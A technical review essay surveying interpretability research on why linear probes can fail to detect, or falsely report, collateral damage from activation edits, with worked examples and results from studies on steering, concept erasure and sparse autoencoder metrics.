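With 50 components removed, the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be statistically reliable, and that is almost as large as the average score. With 500 removed, the score is much more repeatable, but it falls by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion training tokens. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes autoencoders worse.

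For the synthetic test, Chanin used 16,384 random directions as the true features. Each activation is a sum of a few of them, with random strengths. Some features form trees in which siblings never occur together, so a group of four siblings can stand in for four professions. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs, each with 4,096 components, and computed TPP for groups of siblings. To measure each autoencoder's true quality, Chanin paired its directions with the true ones and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs.

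With 10 components removed, the standard setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with this measure. The correlation was higher with 100 and 500 components removed, but at those settings the score falls during training on the real model, so none of the three settings passes both tests. The three correlations were higher (+0.42, +0.75 and +0.71) for rare features that the autoencoders were too small to represent individually, even though there should have been no correlation for those features.

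The synthetic result depends somewhat on the data. On three variants of the synthetic model, the correlation at 10 components was between 0.65 and 0.77. But each variant had only nine autoencoders, including one perfect one and three that Chanin had deliberately broken, and autoencoders that differ this much are easier to rank correctly. On the original data, the correlation was only 0.18 even with the perfect and broken autoencoders included.

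With 10 components removed, SCR's correlation with true quality was +0.65, but a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, the correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers no longer use either score.

These results don't show how much of the problem comes from circularity. The autoencoder stays the same across seeds, so the variation between them is noise from the probes and the sampled texts. A completely circular check could be perfectly repeatable, so this noise isn't evidence of circularity. The synthetic test does show that TPP is a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality, but the number of components removed, or setting them to zero, could also explain this.

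Another of Chanin's experiments shows that TPP and SCR are not completely circular, since both can detect at least one serious fault in the autoencoder. Shuffling the decoder's directions, so that each component adds the wrong one, cut TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. The SCR result is clearer, because TPP's drop is only about one and a half times the spread between seeds. Three other scores in the suite didn't change, because they never use the decoder.

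To isolate circularity, a researcher could rank the components with one set of probes and score the result with another set trained on different texts. Any drop in TPP would estimate how much of the score came from using the same weights and examples for both ranking and scoring. Chanin did not run this comparison, and both sets of probes would still be linear and trained on correlated labels.

### RAPTOR's success rate

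*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for training probes whose weights are then used as directions for steering language models. In its steering experiments, the same probe determines the edit's direction, its size and whether it counts as successful.

As in DIAL, the edit is the smallest step along the probe's weights that reaches a target reading. To steer towards a concept, the target is a probability of 0.9999, which corresponds to a score of about 9.21. If the current score is s and the weight vector has length ‖w‖, the step has length

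α = (9.21 − s) / ‖w‖

For a score of −2 and a weight vector of length 1.5, α is about 7.5. To steer away from a concept, the method uses a target probability of 0.0001 in the same way. Gao and colleagues then report how often the probability reached its target. They count one prompt at one layer as a case, and their eight experiments cover 12,160 cases on topics such as hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment. The success rate was 1.000 in all eight experiments.

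The success rate could hardly have been lower, because α is the solution to the equation that defines success. The rate also counts cases that were not edited because the probability was already extreme enough. These made up 17 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the experiment.

The best argument for such readings is that they can show whether the code carried out the edit. A program might change the wrong layer, use the wrong sign or fail to insert the new activation. For example, Chanin had to patch SAEBench because a newer version of a software library returned activations in a different format, which broke the code for inserting edits. That fault stopped the program with an error message, but others would go unnoticed without a check.

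For this check, the researcher has to read the edited activation from the actual run, because a value calculated separately would look right even if the code never inserted it. Gao and colleagues train each probe on rescaled activations and then convert its weights back to the original scale. A mistake in the conversion would show up in readings from the probe as first trained, but not in readings that use the converted weights, because those would repeat the mistake.

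The size of the edits is more informative than the success rate, because it depends on the model's activations. The median α was between 3.6 and 12.4 across the experiments, but the largest was 249. Edits that large may move the activation far outside its usual range, yet the probe still classifies them as successful.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target doesn't guarantee good text, and they tested the text separately. They gave a model 100 neutral prompts for film reviews, with three random seeds each, and a second language model rated the results without being told which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the intended sentiment averaged 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with a competing type of probe, and 2.88 with RAPTOR's probes, which is still far from extreme. These averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced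 valid text, so they may overstate how well the methods work.

Two published sample outputs come from experiments with a success rate of 1.000, but only one shows the intended change. In that one, steering towards negative sentiment turned praise for a drama into a complaint about "a mediocre thriller". In the other, steering towards hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." Single examples can't show how often steering fails, but the second shows that a probe can assign hate speech a probability close to 1 while the model writes the opposite.

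The success rate also doesn't measure changes to concepts other than the target. When Gao and colleagues steered a model away from hate speech, a sentence about social media became one about climate change. The topic might have changed without steering, since language models often give different answers to the same prompt. But if the edit did cause the change, a probe for hate speech would not have detected it.

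## How can probes report a clean edit when the network's output has changed?

A checking probe can wrongly report a clean edit whenever the downstream network responds to the edit differently than the probe does. This can happen because correlated training labels skew the probe's weights, because the edit produces an activation unlike any that the network normally computes, or because the network encodes the concept in a way that a linear probe at one layer can't detect.

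### Correlated features tilt the probe

The two-coordinate example assumed a beak probe that gave some weight to wing colour. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that ordinary training can produce such a probe even when the extra weight does not improve accuracy. They assume that the activation divides cleanly into features that the concept causes and features for the network's main task, and that the concept features are enough to classify every training example correctly. Their probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the main-task features also separate the concept labels among the examples nearest to the ideal boundary, the trained probe gives those features some weight.

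For example, suppose the first coordinate is wing colour and the second is beak length. The long-beaked birds nearest to the boundary lie at (0.5, 1) and the short-beaked ones at (−0.5, −1), so wing colour matches beak length for these birds. Birds that break the pattern lie further out, at (−0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only beak length and has a margin of 1. A probe with weights in the direction (0.5, 1) also uses wing colour and has a margin of about 1.12. Both classify every bird correctly, but training produces the second because its margin is larger. That probe is tilted 27 degrees from the beak-length axis, so a wing edit that holds its output fixed would damage outputs that depend on the beak, as in the earlier example.

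The lemma requires the correlation only among the hardest examples, so a dataset can look fairly balanced and still tilt the probe's boundary. The lemma strictly covers only maximum-margin classifiers, but logistic probes trained long enough on separable data approach the same boundary.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. We can add numbers to their picture using the tilted weights from the bird example, with profession as the first coordinate and gender as the second. Two people of different gender, at (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), get the same predicted profession because the classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate. Projecting out the tilted gender probe moves them to (−0.4, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.6). The gender probe now outputs zero for both, which suggests that gender is gone. But the classifier,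 which was fair before the edit, now predicts different professions for them purely because of their gender.

A probe's accuracy can mislead in the same way. Kumar and colleagues describe two representations on which a gender probe does no better than guessing and a profession classifier is always right. Only one of them contains no gender information, but maximum-margin training selects the other because that one separates the professions by a wider margin.

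They also tested the repeated projection of *Null It Out* on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept being removed, so a perfect edit would not have changed the predictions. In one experiment, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80 per cent of the examples. Accuracy began to drop after several rounds of projection, and by then changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 per cent. A user who followed the usual advice to stop projecting when accuracy drops would therefore have ended up with a classifier that relied on length more than the original did. Further rounds reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

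Canby and colleagues object that such evidence covers only linear edits that remove a concept. Edits that change a concept's value may do better, and did in their experiments. They also object that earlier studies tested whether someone could fine-tune a model to use the removed concept, when they should have tested whether the model already uses it. This second objection doesn't apply to the sentence-length experiment, where the classifier stayed frozen. The first does limit what the projection results show about other edits. But the lemma describes how a probe gets its weights, so it applies to a checking probe regardless of the edit. Canby and colleagues seem to agree, since they cite Kumar and colleagues as their reason for removing the correlation from the checking probes' training data.

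### Activations that no input produces

Even a probe with perfect weights for natural activations may fail on an activation that no real input would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a toy network that takes a number x and computes three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input but would change the output if an edit moved it.

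Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for x on these three units. Every natural input leaves the second unit at zero, so any penalty on large weights sets the probe's weight on it to zero, and more training data wouldn't change that. At x = 1, adding 2 to the second unit changes the output from 1 to 5 but leaves the probe reading unchanged.

An edit along this probe's own weights would also leave the dormant unit unchanged. In a real network, though, most directions vary at least a little, and a least-squares probe gives larger weights to directions that vary less. If two uncorrelated coordinates predict the label equally well and one has a tenth of the other's spread, the probe gives that one ten times the weight. An edit along the weights then moves it ten times as far, which is a hundred times as far relative to each coordinate's usual spread.

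Makelov and colleagues studied patching, where a researcher copies part of an activation from one input's run into another's. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal between the first two units changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. This makes it look as if the network stores x along that diagonal, although the output normally depends on x only through the third unit.

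They report a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They then patched in activations from sentences that mention the names in the opposite order, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Replacing all the hidden neurons in one layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) strengthened the preference by 8 per cent. Replacing only a single direction among those neurons, found by an optimiser, removed 46.7 per cent of it. When they dropped the part of that direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights, the effect shrank to 13.5 per cent. They concluded that most of the effect came from combining that disconnected part with a normally dormant one.

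Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test would also reject a correct explanation. Everyone agrees that the third unit in the toy network carries x. But after removing the part of that unit's direction that the output weights ignore, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this explanation fails the test too. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the 46.7 per cent effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would call a failure to find any relevant structure.

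The objection about the toy network is convincing, and Makelov and colleagues themselves say that its division into disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is artificial. The objection about GPT-2 is less convincing. Wu and colleagues warn that a large percentage change can be trivial if the model barely favoured either answer to begin with. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7 per cent of that preference on a log scale would leave roughly 6 to 1. That is a real change in the output, even if the top answer usually stays the same. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, the algebra is not in dispute, and it allows an edit to change the output through a direction that barely varies in the probe's training data.

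Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common types of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. They call a shift v harmless if it doesn't change the result of the rest of the computation, ψ, so that ψ(z + v) = ψ(z) for every natural activation z under consideration. They call it pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which are units or directions that stay inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour after the edit. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants the network to give a particular answer.

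Their worked example has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The network predicts class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Natural class-A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the two class averages to one of the class-B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, but the third outputs 0.5, so the network predicts class A as intended, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

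The third unit can also cause damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that this unit also contributes to a class C, along with a context signal that enters after the edited layer. The edited network doesn't choose class C when the signal is below 0.75, but it does when the signal is between 0.75 and 1, where no unedited input would lead to C. No probe on the edited activation can distinguish the two cases, because the activation is the same in both.

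Grant and colleagues had no general method for distinguishing pernicious divergence from harmless divergence. Liu and Chen (2026) proposed one in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* and tested it where they knew the correct classification. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so normal behaviour was unchanged. After each intervention that produced the desired answer, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

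The paper's detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the downstream network with each later MLP neuron clamped to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The table compares this with measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. It gives the probability that each method scores a wrong-mechanism success higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the four models and two tasks, choosing a verb form and choosing a pronoun.

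| Method | Pathway pushes neurons outside their natural range | Pathway keeps every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations, the obvious safeguard to add to a probe check, often did worse than chance here. Interventions that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine interventions did, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger the pathway. The detector does much better in the first column, but it detects neurons outside their natural range, so Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. The second column is the harder test, and its results depend on the model and task. With Qwen2.5-7B and pronouns,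 neither version of the detector beat chance.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range, which suggests that this kind of hidden pathway is rare. But the same test caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range, so it provides almost no evidence about how common such cases are.

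Another of Liu and Chen's experiments comes closer to showing how a probe could miss a change that affects the output. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that changed the model's answer, but barred it from using the direction that normally worked best and the activation's main direction of variation. A linear probe whose weights lay entirely in those two forbidden directions would have registered no change. A trained probe's weights would rarely lie exactly there, so it would probably register some of the change. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, the resulting edits still changed the answer in 24 to 33 per cent of cases on average, depending on the task, and none of these successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen attribute this to the genuine signal extending beyond a few main directions. If so, a probe can miss an edit even when the edit activates no hidden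 pathway.

### Information outside the probe's reach

A network may also encode a concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose a bird has a long beak whenever two coordinates have the same sign, and all four combinations of +1 and −1 are equally common. The best linear probe can only guess, so it gives every bird a probability of one half. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate makes the downstream network process every long-beaked bird as short-beaked, but the probe's output doesn't change.

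Nonlinear probes can help, but each type can miss information that another detects. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erasure method with several. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common label would score 50.1 per cent, a neural-network probe recovered the erased concept with 52.9 per cent accuracy and a nearest-neighbour probe with 57.3 per cent. On another dataset, the neural-network probe was the more accurate of the two. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that a downstream model may still infer an erased concept from other information that the edit preserved, especially when the concept is correlated with the task.

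Retraining the checking probe after the edit can also hide a change in the network's output. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyses edits that shrink some directions of the activation without deleting them. If an edit shrinks a coordinate to a tenth of its size, a newly trained probe can compensate with a weight ten times as large and report that the concept is as readable as before. But the downstream network keeps its old weights and receives a signal only a tenth as strong. A penalty on large weights would reveal some of the loss, but only by stopping the probe from compensating fully.

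In a language model, a probe on one token can miss a change at another token that still affects the answer, because attention moves information between tokens. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines how readable a concept remains when the model is supposed to suppress it. Readings from the last token showed the effect only briefly, in the early layers, while averaging the activations of all tokens showed it across nearly all layers. The experiment didn't edit activations, but a researcher who checked an edit only at the last token could miss a change in the same way.

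Later layers can give an edit effects that the probe's arithmetic doesn't predict. If two probes' weights also serve as editing directions, the inner product w_A·w_B determines both how editing A changes B's reading and how editing B changes A's, so the two effects must have the same sign. Effects on behaviour can have opposite signs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports tests of three language models on 67 behaviours, with another model scoring the text. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, and low similarity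 to the direction for refusing requests did not guarantee that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

Moving the probes to a later layer helped only partly. When probes read the behaviours four or five layers after the edits, their readings had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.45 with the side effects in the text. The measurements of the text were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated halves. All these probes recognised their behaviours reasonably well in ordinary text, so their weak correlation with the side effects suggests that accuracy on unedited text is a poor guide to how well a probe will detect damage.

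Later layers can also undo an edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer changed the probe readings there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same.

### Personality neurons in Llama-3-8B

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) compared probe readings with a model's answers. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement described. A linear probe on the model's activations chose among the same five traits. The researchers then tried to change the choice from the correct trait to another by editing neurons that responded selectively to each trait.

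They chose these neurons by their activations rather than by probe weights. For each neuron, they ranked the statements by how strongly each activated it, then scored the neuron by how consistently statements about one trait ranked highest. They selected the highest-scoring 30 per cent of neurons for each trait. To steer towards a trait, they raised its neurons to very high values, and in the strongest version they also lowered the neurons for the correct trait. They counted a change in the choice as a success if it moved to the intended trait, and as spillover if it moved to any other wrong trait.

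For some traits, the probe readings moved to the intended trait more than 80 per cent of the time, with little spillover. The model's own answers did so roughly 50 per cent of the time at best. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. When the researchers steered towards agreeableness or negative emotionality, spillover was about as common as success, and the answers often shifted to extraversion instead.

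The clean probe readings and the damage to other traits in the answers come from different edits, so they don't show that the probes missed the damage. For the probe readings, Harada and Hamada edited neurons only in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. For the answers, they selected neurons from the whole model. Editing layer 16 alone almost never moved the answers to the intended trait, so the edit with clean probe readings had little of its intended effect on the answers. They report no probe readings for the edit that damaged other traits, and a probe might have detected that damage.

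The study does show that a successful probe reading can greatly overstate an edit's effect on the model's answers. Its evidence about collateral damage is weaker, partly because of the mismatch and partly because the study used the same 60 statements, only twelve per trait, to select the neurons, set their new values and measure the result. Its definition of spillover may also hide some damage, because it counts only changes in which trait scores highest. An edit could raise the probe's score for extraversion considerably and still count as a clean success, as long as the intended trait came first.

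## How can probes report damage that the network ignores?

In the earlier bird example, the plain wing edit caused a false alarm because the beak probe gave weight to a coordinate that the beak-dependent output ignores. Correlated labels can cause this, but even with unlimited and perfectly balanced data, a probe may give weight to coordinates that carry no information about its concept, because they help it cancel noise.

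### Weights that cancel noise

The evening light that made the bird's wings look brown may also affect other parts of the activation. Suppose the first coordinate is beak length plus brightness, and the second is brightness alone. The best beak probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second coordinate gets as much weight as the first, although it can't predict beak length on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting as a feature that can improve an image classifier's predictions despite being unrelated to the label.

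Suppose that correcting the wings lowers the second coordinate by 0.5, which raises the beak reading by 0.5. If the downstream network takes its beak information from the first coordinate alone, or corrects for brightness using some other part of the activation, the outputs that depend on the beak stay the same and the alarm is false. But if the network subtracts the second coordinate just as the probe does, those outputs change too and the alarm is correct, even though the probe's weights are the same in both cases.

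Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call weights like (1, −1) a filter. They contrast the filter with the pattern, here (1, 0), which shows how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. They were concerned that neuroscientists read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. A surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong tissue.

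A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern would be the best choice for amplification alone, but to suppress strong noise the filter must turn away from the pattern, towards a right angle with the noise. The *Fisher discriminant*, a standard linear classifier, makes this compromise explicit:

w = Σ⁻¹D

Here D is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and Σ is the covariance of the coordinates within each class. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first coordinate. The covariance is

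Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

and the formula gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, although its correlation with the label in their sample is only 0.04. The combination is still worth having, because its correlation with the label is 0.92, against 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. But an edit that raises the second coordinate by one standard deviation, about 0.39, moves the reading by 0.77. That is a quarter of the gap between the two classes' average readings.

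Anyone who has the activations can recover the pattern from the filter. If a share p of the examples have the concept, the covariance of all the activations together is Σ + p(1 − p)DDᵀ. Multiplying this by w = Σ⁻¹D gives

D + p(1 − p)D(DᵀΣ⁻¹D) = [1 + p(1 − p)DᵀΣ⁻¹D] × D

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the result points along D. In the example, with equal classes, the weights (1, 2) become (2.67, 0).

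A researcher could therefore check an edit by measuring how far it moves the activation along D, which would avoid the false alarm in this example. But this would measure the concept less accurately, because it no longer cancels the noise. The measurement also depends only on the activations, so it can't show which coordinates the downstream network uses.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

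Sadeghi and Becker measured how far these two directions differ in three language models. They computed a series of directions from

(Σ + λI)⁻¹D

and scaled each to length 1. A small λ gives the covariance more influence, as in the Fisher discriminant, while a large λ brings the direction close to D. They used every direction both to read a concept from held-out texts and to steer the model. Since a stronger push changes more of everything, they compared the steering effects at a fixed side effect, meaning the same small average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

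With the best reading directions, a text that had the concept scored higher than one that lacked it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with only 60 to 89 per cent for D. But steering almost always worked best with directions closer to D. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best one for reading shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as D did. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as D, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this exception largely to a mismatch between the texts they used for reading and for steering.

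The geometry suggests that such a probe could easily report damage where there is none. The directions near the best reading setting had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with D, so an edit of length 1 along D would change the reading by that amount. An edit of the same length along the part of the probe's weights at right angles to D would change it by 0.89 to 0.97. If only movement along D affected behaviour, the probe would respond mostly to changes that don't affect behaviour.

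That assumption is only roughly true. Sadeghi and Becker used it to predict the steering results and correctly located the best steering directions for both concepts in all three models. But they underestimated several of the effects, especially for sentiment and for Gemma, so movement at right angles to D also had some influence. They tested how well each direction changes its own concept and did not measure false alarms about other concepts. A checking probe for a non-target concept gets the same kind of training, so it probably has similar excess sensitivity, but this is an inference.

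The angle between a probe's weights and a direction known to control the behaviour might help researchers identify false alarms. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured such angles in the small model Gemma 2-2B-it, using questions about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe could separate the two kinds of question perfectly. One direction that detected invented names was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model decline to answer, a cosine of 0.12. Across four models, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Adding another detecting direction, the difference between average activations, made the model refuse less often and so invent more answers.

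Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle to predict whether a direction will steer. They found that independently constructed directions were nearly at right angles even for a behaviour that was easy to control, wrapping output in code formatting. The two directions that detected invented names were also about 83 degrees apart, although both separated the questions almost perfectly. Many different directions can therefore detect the same concept, so a large angle between one of them and a controlling direction is expected whether or not that direction steers the model, and isn't a good reason to dismiss a probe's report of damage.

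### Two copies of one concept

A network may store the same information in more than one place, and the probe and the downstream network may use different copies. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for such copies in BERT by splitting each 768-number activation into halves and estimating how much information each half held about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. In the original BERT, the halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), while the whole activation held 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the whole would have held 4.8. The method estimates lower bounds, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but the second half alone seems to contain nearly all the information about depth.

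Their remedy is the *dropout probe*, which is trained with a random selection of the activation's numbers set to zero. The selection changes with every batch of examples. A probe that relied on one copy would fail whenever that copy was missing, so training pushes it to use all of them. An edit based on this probe changes all the copies, including any that the network uses.

Adding dropout to a probe sometimes made its edits much more effective. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", BERT should fill the gap with "were" if the girl and the dog are both tall, and with "was" if the man saw the girl and only the dog is tall. Tucker and colleagues edited the activations to favour one reading or the other. Edits made with one standard type of probe had little or no effect on the choice of verb, but the effect was much larger when the same type of probe had 40 per cent dropout. They also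 found that some versions of BERT fine-tuned for other tasks used grammatical structure, where earlier methods had found no evidence of it.

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, tried the idea on an image classifier, a case closer to the bird example. The classifier chose among ten kinds of object and was right about 51 per cent of the time. Edits based on a linear probe, which supplied information about whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle, raised its accuracy to 53 per cent, and adding dropout to the probe raised it to 54. In a simulated road junction, where the edits supplied information about traffic hidden from a car, dropout made no significant difference. The benefit of dropout probably depends on how much redundancy a network has.

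These experiments used dropout probes to make edits. Using them to check edits would help less. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value in unedited activations, and the downstream network uses only the second. A standard probe uses the first, while a dropout probe uses both equally.

| Edit | Standard probe | Dropout probe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first copy by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
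| Raise the second copy by 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

The standard probe reports damage from the harmless edit in the first row and misses the damage from the harmful edit in the second. The dropout probe detects the damage in the second row, but it still reports damage in the first, and its reading is the same for both edits. An ordinary penalty on squared weights would have a similar effect, since it also divides the weight equally between two identical copies. If one copy has a larger scale or less noise, the penalised probe gives that copy more weight, whether or not the network uses it.

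### Readings that overstate the effect

With two copies, observing more unedited activations doesn't reveal which one the network uses, because the copies never differ until someone edits one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two photographs have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the network outputs 1 for the first and 3 for the second. One downstream network outputs the first coordinate. Another outputs the first coordinate plus five times the second. Both fit the observations, but raising the second coordinate by 1 doesn't change the first network's output and raises the second network's output by 5.

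The *span* of the differences between observed activations contains every linear combination of those differences. Guo and colleagues show that if the average edit has any part outside this span, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. No probe or other statistic computed from those observations can then determine the effect. A larger sample usually has a larger span, so the result is most restrictive for small samples. In their experiments, each group had at most eleven prompts, and the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the span.

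Someone with access to the network can do better by computing the *gradient* of its output, which gives how much the output changes per unit change in each coordinate. One backward pass computes the whole gradient for a prompt. The dot product of the edit and the gradient then predicts the edit's effect, at least for small edits.

Guo and colleagues compare this prediction with the one implied by a linear probe. They show that the difference between the probe's prediction and the average gradient prediction always equals

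Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The *Stein residual* arises when the output is a curved function of the activation, so the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. The *omitted-variable term* arises when the probe relies on coordinates that normally move together but the edit moves only some of them. The *edit–gradient covariance* arises when the size of the edit varies with the network's sensitivity to it across prompts. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each, and the last column below adds the change in the output that the full edit would cause.

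| Source of the difference | Usual activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two identical coordinates | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Only the omitted-variable example is a false alarm, and it repeats the two-copies case. In the first row, the probe underestimates the effect. In the last row, the probe predicts the full edit's effect exactly, while the gradient, which describes only small changes, predicts twice the actual effect.

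To see which prediction does better in practice, Guo and colleagues tested four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They used components from sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions discussed earlier. For each component, they used a linear probe to predict the log-probability of the answer from the component's score at the last token. They compared the probe's coefficient with the effect of moving the activation along that component's direction.

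The probes greatly overstated the effects. For components selected by a statistical test of importance, the median gradient-based effect was roughly 22 to 36 times smaller than the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. For components selected for their large coefficients, the measured effect of a small step was typically 130 to 400 times smaller than the coefficient. Selecting for large coefficients may favour exaggerated ones, but the probes also overstated the effects in the first group. The gradient matched the measured effect of small steps almost exactly, but at five times a component's highest observed activation, it was wrong by more than half of its own size for most components.

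Guo and colleagues also removed single components and checked whether the gradient and the probe had predicted the direction of the change in the output. Where the output changed, the gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's figure looks worse than guessing partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, where many components were never active, so it predicted that removing them would do nothing. In these cases the probe is closer to missing a real effect than to reporting damage that the network ignores.

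In one case, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 per cent as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the component ranked first in the importance test barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent with an edit only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this case after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

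All these probes predict the model's output, whereas a checking probe predicts a concept label such as "long beak", so applying the results to concept probes is an inference. The reasoning about spans and copies should carry over because it doesn't depend on what the probe predicts. The ratios don't carry over, because a change in a concept's score isn't a prediction about the output and has different units. Still, if probes trained to predict the output overstate an edit's effect on it this much, the size of a concept probe's reading is unlikely to reliably indicate the size of the damage.

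### Components that move the probe but not the answer

Two other 2026 studies used concept probes and found that the components that most influence a probe's score are mostly not the ones that most influence the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's components twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.10.

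They then removed sets of 16 components. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe moved its reading by a relative 0.24, but changed 6 per cent of the answers. Removing components that ranked high on both lists moved the reading by only 0.05, but changed 13 per cent of the answers. Judging damage by the probe's reading would therefore put the two edits in the wrong order. Removing random components changed 1 per cent of the answers, so the components that ranked high only for the probe still had some effect on the answers. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing slightly larger sets changed 8.5 per cent of the answers for the probe-only components and 12.2 per cent for those on both lists.

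Part of the mismatch comes from ranking components by the probe's weights without considering how active they are. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 components by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers.

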